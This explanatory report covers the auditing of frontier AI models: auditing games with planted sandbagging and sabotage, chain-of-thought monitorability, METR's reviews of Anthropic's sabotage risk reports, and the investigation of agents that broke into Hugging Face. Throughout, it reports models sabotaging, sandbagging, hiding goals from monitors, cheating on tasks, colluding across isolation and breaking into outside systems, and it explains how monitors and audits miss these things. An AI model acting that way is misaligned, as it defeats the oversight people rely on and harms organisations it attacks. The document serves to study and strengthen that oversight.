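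The researcher identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of guilt above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each innocent model. On its own, Petri flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had usually scored the individual transcripts correctly, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. He found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for misbehaviour or strangeness.

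This is encouraging, but the auditor worked for the company that made the models and had tools built for those models. Outside evaluators would usually start with fewer advantages. The result also applies only to saboteurs that don't try to hide.

Another drawback of human games is that nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* so that an AI investigator could play repeatedly. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

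The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. This tool had a second model write many varied openings, let the target continue them as plain text and gave the investigator the results. Tools that read or changed the target's internals helped with some models and hurt with others, and none did as well overall as the best tools that did not access them.

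This result is weak evidence about what a skilled human team could do with white-box access, though it seems to contradict the case for deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the investigator used its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a basic version of the text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it. It also sometimes misread the right evidence. For example, one planted behaviour made a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from Petri described this directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. A more capable investigator might have got more from the same tools.

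The investigator's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with conversation alone. Evaluators don't know which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble.

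| Game | Planted fault | Who searched | Time | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without fine-tuning | Sandbagging | 3–4 people | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 innocent models |
| Taylor and colleagues, with fine-tuning | Sandbagging | The same team | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | One person with Petri | 2 hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
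| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 14 behaviours | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25,000 tokens a run | 35.5% of runs | No innocent models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 14 behaviours | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25,000 tokens a run | 58.0% of runs | No innocent models |

The success rates in the last two rows are generous, because the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer would soon stop listening to a real evaluator who sent it ten accusations, at most one of them true. Human teams have also done well in at least one harder search. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and others in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it.

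### Planted faults and natural ones

All these games rely on planted faults resembling ones that might arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to catch, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model and leaves traces that an investigator can read. Taylor and colleagues warn that theirs may be too hard to catch, because the red team trained the models directly to underperform. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, though it might also adapt to attempts to catch it.

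Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested whether planting a fault in a model damages the rest of it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. One published set of small models followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their original training had taught them to answer only yes or no, and they had lost much of their ability to explain themselves. An evaluator who asked one for its reasons got no useful answer, though an undamaged model with the same rule might have given one.

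Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that kept the hidden rule, then tested whether nine auditing tools could recover it. One of the tools, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. In another published set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are correlations in models of only one or two billion parameters, but they suggest that an auditing tool can look useless because researchers tested it on a broken model.

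A later set of models by the same group comes closer to natural faults. These models have demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, which a medical model could plausibly pick up from ordinary training data. But someone still chose those biases and knew what they were. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, found a fault that nobody had planted when they noticed that GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks described as safety research. How many similar faults they missed is unknown.

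### What the chain of thought adds

A model's actions can look the same whether its reasons are good or bad. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, an employee pressed a model to deploy another AI system without authorisation. The model checked the rule he cited, found that it did not exist and refused, as a careful assistant should. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass. But the model had written in its chain of thought that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and had considered that, if the request was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom to carry out that sabotage later.

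Reading the chain of thought therefore raises *d*, the share of failures that an evaluator notices. O'Brien says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this method. An incriminating passage is stronger evidence of a fault than the lack of one is evidence that there is no fault, because a model can reach a decision without writing down its real reasons. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

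In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' chain of thought had become harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information, and better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI safety document that calls the decrease "substantial". Forkast reported that the score on OpenAI's measure of how well the model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. Forkast called this an improvement, and it may be one for customers who want the model to follow instructions, but it is bad for evaluators because a model that can shape its reasoning on request can probably also leave things out.

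When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and it found no sign that the model concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. In its other tests, Astra respected safety and security limits more often than its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

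The two findings make each other harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the monitors caught 80 of 100 cases of misbehaviour by Sol, and 40 cases by Astra. If they also caught 80 per cent of Astra's cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times, half as often as Sol. If they caught only 40 per cent, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. The second possibility may be remote, because the monitors also see what a model does, and a deleted file leaves evidence whatever the model writes. An evaluator would still want to know the catch rate for each model before accepting the comparison.

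Reports differ on how far the model's design is to blame. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through some layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Forkast linked this design to less legible reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could not read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

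Other records may also become less dependable. In an October 2026 post, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as any critical security system. If a model can alter the logs, they may not give evaluators an independent check on its reasoning.

### Using models to audit models

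Nobody can carefully read 2,100 long transcripts in two hours, so evaluators increasingly have AI systems do the first reading and often design the tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4. One of them found that when two copies of the model talked to each other for long enough, they very often drifted into expressions of spiritual bliss. Nobody had planted this behaviour. It was more odd than dangerous, but it shows that an AI auditor can find natural faults as well as planted ones.

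AI auditors also make mistakes that a person might not. In the sandbagging game, one AI auditor examined Baobab, a model that was not sandbagging and had scored 49.9 per cent on a set of science questions. The auditor suggested that Baobab might have aimed for almost exactly half marks to look neither weak nor strong. A human reader would probably have called the score a coincidence, although the humans on the blue team also came to suspect Baobab.

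An AI auditor may also be unwilling to make the harmful requests a test requires. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents with realistic harmful requests, found that existing AI auditors either refused to play a malicious user or failed to draw out harmful work. If the auditor won't ask for anything dangerous, the test can't show whether the model would comply, and the estimate of risk comes out too low.

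The more basic objection is that using one model to judge another is circular. A judge that learned from similar data by similar methods may classify the same bad behaviour as normal. Suppose two judges each miss 10 per cent of faults. Together they miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same faults. In the second case, their agreement makes evaluators more confident without catching any more faults.

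Researchers often use a model to help evaluate itself or a close relative. Treutlein and colleagues made all their saboteurs from one model, then used that same model to judge whether the training had worked. O'Brien notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex each helped debug the software for their own evaluations. A deceptive model could have tampered with that software.

A little evidence suggests that models don't simply favour other models from their own family. Li and colleagues found that a model rated conversations by its own family and by others as almost equally test-like, with average scores of 0.50 and 0.52. But deciding whether a model behaved badly is a different task from recognising a test, and a judge could still be lenient towards its own family when doing it.

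Evaluators can reduce the circularity by using judges from several developers and by checking actions mechanically where possible. For example, a short program can confirm whether a file still exists. Evaluators can also measure how much a judge misses by adding transcripts with known violations. If an evaluator adds 100 of these and the judge flags 60, *d* is about 0.6 for violations of that kind. After 1,000 clean tests, if the model did not recognise any of them as tests, the evaluator would then report a limit of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.3. The known violations have to be about as subtle as the ones the evaluator is worried about, or the judge will look better than it is.

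## Two examinations followed from question to verdict

After an auditing game, the people who planted the fault can tell the searchers whether they were right. Nobody could do that for METR in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR had to judge a written argument, mostly from evidence that Anthropic already had or produced on request. A year later, METR staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, where the harm had already happened and there was no argument to judge.

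### The claim under review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models Anthropic had in use that summer. They wrote it as practice for duties the company might later take on under its own safety policy. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it from outside.

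Anthropic had considered nine ways in which sabotage might prepare the ground for a catastrophe, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For example, a model might do deliberately poor work on safety research, or tamper with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic also made three general claims about its model Claude Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
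- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

A saboteur needs ability, concealment and a motive, so strong evidence that any one is missing would make the risk low. METR could therefore doubt one claim without rejecting the conclusion.

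### The checklist and what came after it

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR written replies, interviews with staff and existing documents. The documents included the full report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomous ability in the company's safety policy. A company can't easily tailor a record to a reviewer's question if it wrote the record earlier for another purpose, though it can still choose which records to share.

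Early on, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, in which an evaluator lists factual assumptions that its conclusion depends on and asks the developer to confirm them. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. The left-hand column below paraphrases some of the assumptions.

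| Assumption | Why the review depends on it |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would quietly lower a dangerous ability | Test scores might otherwise understate what the model could do |
| Nobody penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought | The model might have learned to leave such thoughts out |
| The model does not do an especially large amount of computation between one visible token and the next | It might otherwise reason about a test without writing anything down |
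| Monitors that should have caught deliberate underperformance found none at any stage of training | Sandbagging would make the evidence of weakness worthless |
| METR's access let it draw out performance close to the best seen inside the company | Outside tests would otherwise set the limit too low |
| Anthropic knew nothing else that researchers would consider essential | METR could not list every fact it might need |

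The assumption about computation would need careful checking for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose looped design lets it compute more before it writes anything.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check them, it asked the company to let employees read the completed checklist, and then asked to interview employees who had not yet seen it. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong, it would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching one of them, while ten interviews would have a chance of about 89 per cent.

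METR also followed up on five points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it knew about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had raised concerns through whistleblowing. Anthropic shared evidence on the monitors and the persona, and said it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage.

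METR also asked about effective compute, an estimate of how much computing power a model's performance would have taken with a fixed set of algorithms. A large jump in it between two models would make the older one a poor guide to the newer. Anthropic explained its method and later supplied more details, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

The remaining request led to a correction. In the checklist, Anthropic had indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the original answer as an attestation, a formal statement that a fact is true, the mistake would have stayed in the report. Anthropic may well have believed its first answer, which is a good reason to ask what an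 answer is based on.

### How METR graded the argument

METR assessed each major claim in three ways. For adequacy of information, it judged whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or had left gaps that a little more information could fill. For analytical rigour, it judged whether the reasoning supported the claim with the right degree of confidence. It stated separately whether it agreed with the claim, taking into account evidence from elsewhere.

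METR used three ratings for adequacy and rigour. "Sufficient" meant that METR had found no problems, or only minor ones. "Non-critical" meant at least one significant issue, which made the claim more uncertain but didn't affect the main conclusion. "Critical" meant a problem severe enough for METR to disagree significantly with that conclusion. METR recorded agreement in a separate column, so it could accept a claim and still give the case for it a low rating.

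METR graded 16 claims in this way. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other two and rated none "critical". An earlier draft of the review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. The difference of eleven is not the number of problems Anthropic fixed, because some issues in the final list were new and the company had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation or other messages. The lower numbers reflect an argument that improved during the review, so they are little guide to how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider read it.

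One of the three significant issues was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Tampering with training data, for example, might be much harder in a company that checks its data carefully. Another issue was that Opus 4 might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for.

### Could Opus 4 hide a bad aim?

The main disagreement was about whether the model could have concealed deceptive motives. Anthropic argued that a model with such motives would almost certainly have shown some sign of them, because hiding them would have required devising a strategy without writing out any of its reasoning. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for a model that struggled with complex tasks.

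METR replied that hiding an aim need not be complex. Opus 4 might have learned not to mention certain things, much as a person can avoid a subject without planning to. Reinforcement learning could have taught it this, especially since Anthropic had indicated in its answers that there was some pressure on the chain of thought. Recognising a test might also be simple enough to do without written reasoning.

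Anthropic had related evidence from training, when it had caught Opus 4 cheating on programming tasks and had trained against this. Mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic argued that the mentions should have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its cheating.

METR did not find this convincing, because it is not obvious how the two rates would compare in a model that was learning to hide its cheating. If Opus 4 had learned to cheat in ways that neither check detected, both rates could have fallen together.

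METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4 had limited abilities, and experience with earlier models gave no strong reason to expect a hidden tendency to sabotage. METR thought very expensive software around the model might make it reliable on hour-long programming tasks, but considered this far below the ability dangerous sabotage would require. Its doubts about concealment therefore lowered its confidence only slightly.

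This reasoning relies mostly on the model's weakness, so it gets less reassuring as models improve. It also depends on the weakness being real. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then use it less. METR thought such a model might prefer to avoid attention and wait for a better opportunity.

### Four criteria for redactions

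Anthropic showed METR the full report alongside the version it planned to publish, and asked for public comment on the redactions, the confidential passages that it had removed. The two sides used four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information has the company removed, and how much?
- Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons that the company gives in public?
- Balance: has the company weighed its legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
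- Materiality: does any removed passage bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how successive models differ and how far some internal research had got. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers knew the company had cut nothing else. METR found the redactions reasonable on balance.

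The only removed details material to METR's assessment concerned the differences between Opus 4, its predecessor and the slightly newer Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them but recommended a summary, and the company added a description of what it had shared. Readers could then see that part of METR's judgement depended on figures they did not have.

### How the reviews changed in 2026

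METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by early November 2026, on terms that varied a good deal.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, checklist, written replies, talks with staff | Review before publication, which METR understood as a check for confidential material |
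| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Redaction and veto |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Public report, a confidential supplement, material from the March review | Redaction and veto |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report | Private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Redaction of non-public information |

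Anthropic did not use its veto over the March, May and October reviews. METR had written in the spring that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions, and the November terms did so. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, the same verdict as for Opus 4. The reasons for that verdict had become weaker. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, and METR marked its agreement as "uncertain". METR thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated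 on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed better supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had thought it already possible. According to the March review, all five changed their answers after Anthropic went back to them.

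METR and Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections in private. Anthropic sent METR more information about an automated scan for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power, including that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. Staff had given those tasks a basic check, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could do suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

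The March review came in two versions, one about the report as METR first received it in February and one about Anthropic's revision. The revision let METR drop two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR recommends the version about the original report. Readers could now compare the two versions, whereas in 2025 they had seen only what remained after the corrections.

In May, METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, returned to the survey, which Anthropic was using as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy to be informative. METR now had the survey questions, and found that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have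 chosen that answer.

Anthropic had also contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk. If four people had misread the question, two in each direction, the follow-up would have corrected the two who overstated the model's ability and left the other two wrong. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

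METR also learned that one of the five had not directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a negative. The March review had therefore repeated a mistaken account of the survey. METR had questioned how the survey was done, but it learned of the miscount only when Anthropic gave it more detail in correspondence for the May review.

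METR found the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own test results and on the fact that nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. The March verdict was also based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. An evaluator can't use that kind of evidence before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful, or for a model that the company never releases.

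**October and November.** By August, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), its argument about misalignment had grown to eight main claims, some with several subclaims. One limitation listed in the report was that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, which was close to METR's objection in March. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report, so they could assess whether the argument held together but not compare it with the records behind it. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but their conclusions stayed the same.

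The November review was part of METR's much deeper study of how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In May, METR had objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance if people only chose the direction. With the company's internal data, METR could examine that possibility itself, and it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile updated its threshold for automated AI research, so the May and November verdicts may be about somewhat different questions.

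### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had to work out for themselves what needed explaining. METR published its list of questions for such cases on 28 July. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI, whereas METR had spent almost ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's first report, when there was no emergency.

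The investigators had records of what the agents had done and written. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The difference affects the remedy. If the agents were seeking only the answers, OpenAI could remove most of the incentive by storing the answers elsewhere. But an agent that will break into another company's systems to learn how its work is scored could do the same on any task where it expects a score, even one without an answer key.

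METR's conclusion about motive was tentative, and the evidence supported little more. Agents' messages are useful evidence of their reasons, but as METR itself argued about Opus 4, a model may act on a reason it never writes down. One way to test the explanation would be to give the same model a similar task and tell it exactly how the scoring works. The explanation would look stronger if the model then stayed inside the test environment, but investigators would have to look for another if it broke out anyway. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not run this test or establish whether the model would attack again or whether a proposed remedy would stop it.

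They also depended on OpenAI for the records, and would have missed major findings if they had stopped at the first, less complete set.

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how easily a company can miss part of its own record. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents in July. METR's request for records led Anthropic to find a fourth in August, before METR had analysed any of them. While gathering the transcripts, the company discovered a set that its search had missed, and the fourth incident was in that set.

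Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other incident as severe. The scan also found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But if a scan catches each incident independently with probability *d*, it catches all four with probability *d*⁴, which is above 5 per cent whenever *d* is more than about 0.47. A scan that misses half of all incidents could therefore still have found all four. Finding them again was also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

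The fourth incident happened in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems during a test. When METR reviewed the sabotage risk from that model in March, it was partly reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. The break-in did not contradict that record, because it happened in a test, but neither METR nor, apparently, Anthropic knew about it in March. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be more credible.

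### Criticising an argument and building one

In its reviews of the risk reports, METR started from Anthropic's written claims. That made the work quicker and the criticism more exact. METR could point to a particular sentence, ask what supported it and mark it as weak if the answer was poor. Missing evidence counted against Anthropic because Anthropic had claimed the risk was low.

At OpenAI, missing evidence weakened the investigators' own account. They had days to choose the questions, find the relevant records and offer an explanation. If they overlooked a possible cause, they had no list of claims that would have revealed the omission. But nobody had chosen in advance which explanation they should spend their time on.

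A developer can steer the reviewer by how it frames the argument, even if it hides nothing. Anthropic's question, which its survey also addressed, was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research. METR noticed that partial automation might be dangerous too, but could investigate this properly only after getting access to much more than the report. In the March review, METR also asked Anthropic to restore a condition from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. Without that condition, Anthropic could reach the same conclusion even if a company with weaker safeguards began using Claude heavily.

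Incident investigations could follow the reviews by having the developer set out what it thinks caused the incident, which evidence supports this and what would prove it wrong. Outsiders could then challenge those claims, as METR challenged Anthropic's, while keeping enough time, data and model access to pursue causes the developer had not considered. They should write down their own questions before reading the company's explanation, because it is much harder to think of alternatives afterwards.

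## Talking with the people who are examined

METR could not have spotted the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey from the published total, but anyone who had read the replies could have pointed it out. Evaluators often need information like this, which someone at the company knows but which isn't in any document an outsider would think to request.

### What the files leave out

A table of test results shows how a model scored, but rarely what the people running the test had expected. Suppose engineers thought a new model would fail about 20 of 100 tasks, and it fails two. They may be pleased, or suspect that the scoring program is broken. An evaluator who only reads the table accepts the good score, but a surprised engineer could tell her which part of the program to check.

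Files also tend to omit work that a team dropped. Suppose a model has a real fault and a team tries five versions of a test, each with an 80 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one version misses the fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If the team reports only that version, it may sincerely believe that the other four were badly designed. The evaluator can't judge whether they were unless she knows they existed, and the people who ran them are the most likely to tell her about them.

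Auditors can also misread a company's own terms. One team may call a conversation "flagged" as soon as an automatic monitor marks it, and another only after a person has confirmed the problem. An auditor who compares their figures without knowing this could see a large difference where there is none. When Anthropic first told METR that training had put "negligible" pressure on its model's chain of thought, the word seemed clear enough until METR asked for details.

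Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio why evaluators should interview employees: "They help you find your blind spots. They tell you what you're missing."

Employees can also be wrong, because they forget or because they have a grudge or a project to defend. An evaluator learns more by asking about particular events than by asking for opinions. She can ask "When did the monitor last miss something, and how did you find out?" and then look up the incident, whereas "Is the monitoring good?" invites a yes. She can also put the same question to two people separately, and ask each of them who would disagree with their answer.

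### Learning the language

Evaluators can't do any of this unless they can follow the conversation. In 2002 Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, introduced the term interactional expertise for the ability to talk competently with specialists about their field without being able to do their work. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists for a long time, and Collins and Evans think reading is not enough.

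Since the 1970s, Collins had studied physicists who search for gravitational waves. One of his examples is a paper that Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published in 1996 with new evidence for his claim to have detected the waves. A trained physicist from another field could have followed the paper and taken it seriously. Specialists ignored it because they had stopped believing Weber's results years before, but a reader could not have learned that from the paper.

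Collins later tested his own expertise. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins. The test covered only one man and a handful of questions, so it shows that such fluency is possible but not how common it is. Some philosophers, including Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger, also disputed how far anyone can master a field's language without taking part in its practice.

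AI evaluators have contributory expertise in some of the practice, because they run models, write tests and fine-tune. But hardly anyone outside the largest developers has trained a frontier model, so evaluators depend on what they have learned about training from people who have, either in conversation or by working with them in a previous job. METR's assurance checklist suggests that its staff have learned a good deal. A person without interactional expertise would not have thought to ask whether anyone had penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought.

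According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, admitted afterwards that there were no good approaches for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt described as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Talking more with OpenAI's staff could have helped the team decide what to read first, but it could not have given them a method that the staff also lacked. Interactional expertise depends on a community of specialists who already know the subject, and that community barely exists for large groups of agents.

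Fluency also goes out of date. General knowledge, such as how reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide a fault, may last for years. But local details, such as which monitor feeds into training, what a team means by "flagged" and whom to ask about the test environment, can change with the next model. Someone who understood OpenAI's models well in June 2026 would have had to learn about looped transformers by September.

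Nobody seems to have measured how fast this knowledge goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator's remaining local knowledge shrinks by a tenth each month after she leaves. She would still have about 53 per cent of it after six months and 28 per cent after a year. An evaluator who visits once a year would then spend much of each visit relearning how the company works. This is one reason to station evaluators inside the company. Anthropic gives a similar reason, which is that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a developer's systems and what the developer understands.

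### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay as a first step towards slowing AI development. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Infobae links the timing of these pledges to a run of incidents, roughly one every two weeks since late August, in which AI agents acted outside their instructions.

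"Employee-level" access is a loose standard because an accountant and a research engineer at the same company can open very different files. In October, METR made it more specific, saying that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. By that definition, an embedded evaluator needs access to whatever the company's own safety researchers use, but not to its payroll records.

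Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to work to. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Such a delay is normal when security researchers report a software flaw, because publishing it earlier would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker if assessors find that a manager ignored a warning.

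The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One Reuters source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that any redactions or limits on access be made public. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

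### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

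This rule makes sharing the default. An employee who wants to mention a strange result only has to check whether it falls into one of three categories. The rule doesn't oblige her to talk, so METR still depends on employees being willing to share.

The architecture category may cause trouble because one assumption in METR's 2025 checklist, that the model does not do an unusually large amount of computation between visible tokens, depends on the architecture. Anthropic could confirm that the assumption holds without explaining the design, but METR would have to trust the answer on a point it might most want to check itself.

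Anthropic can't veto what METR's team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, but not what they cover. For most of METR's earlier reviews, Anthropic held a veto but did not use it. Even an unused veto can influence a report, because the writers know about it while they choose their words.

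Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. METR, in the highest tier, can dispute redactions in public, and so can evaluators in the middle tier. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review of the August report. Anthropic was also working with Accenture, which it pays.

The agreement covers only the team of six, and its enforceable terms separate them from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but what the six learn about how Anthropic's people talk and work also stays with them. If they left, METR would have their published reports but would have to start the conversations again.

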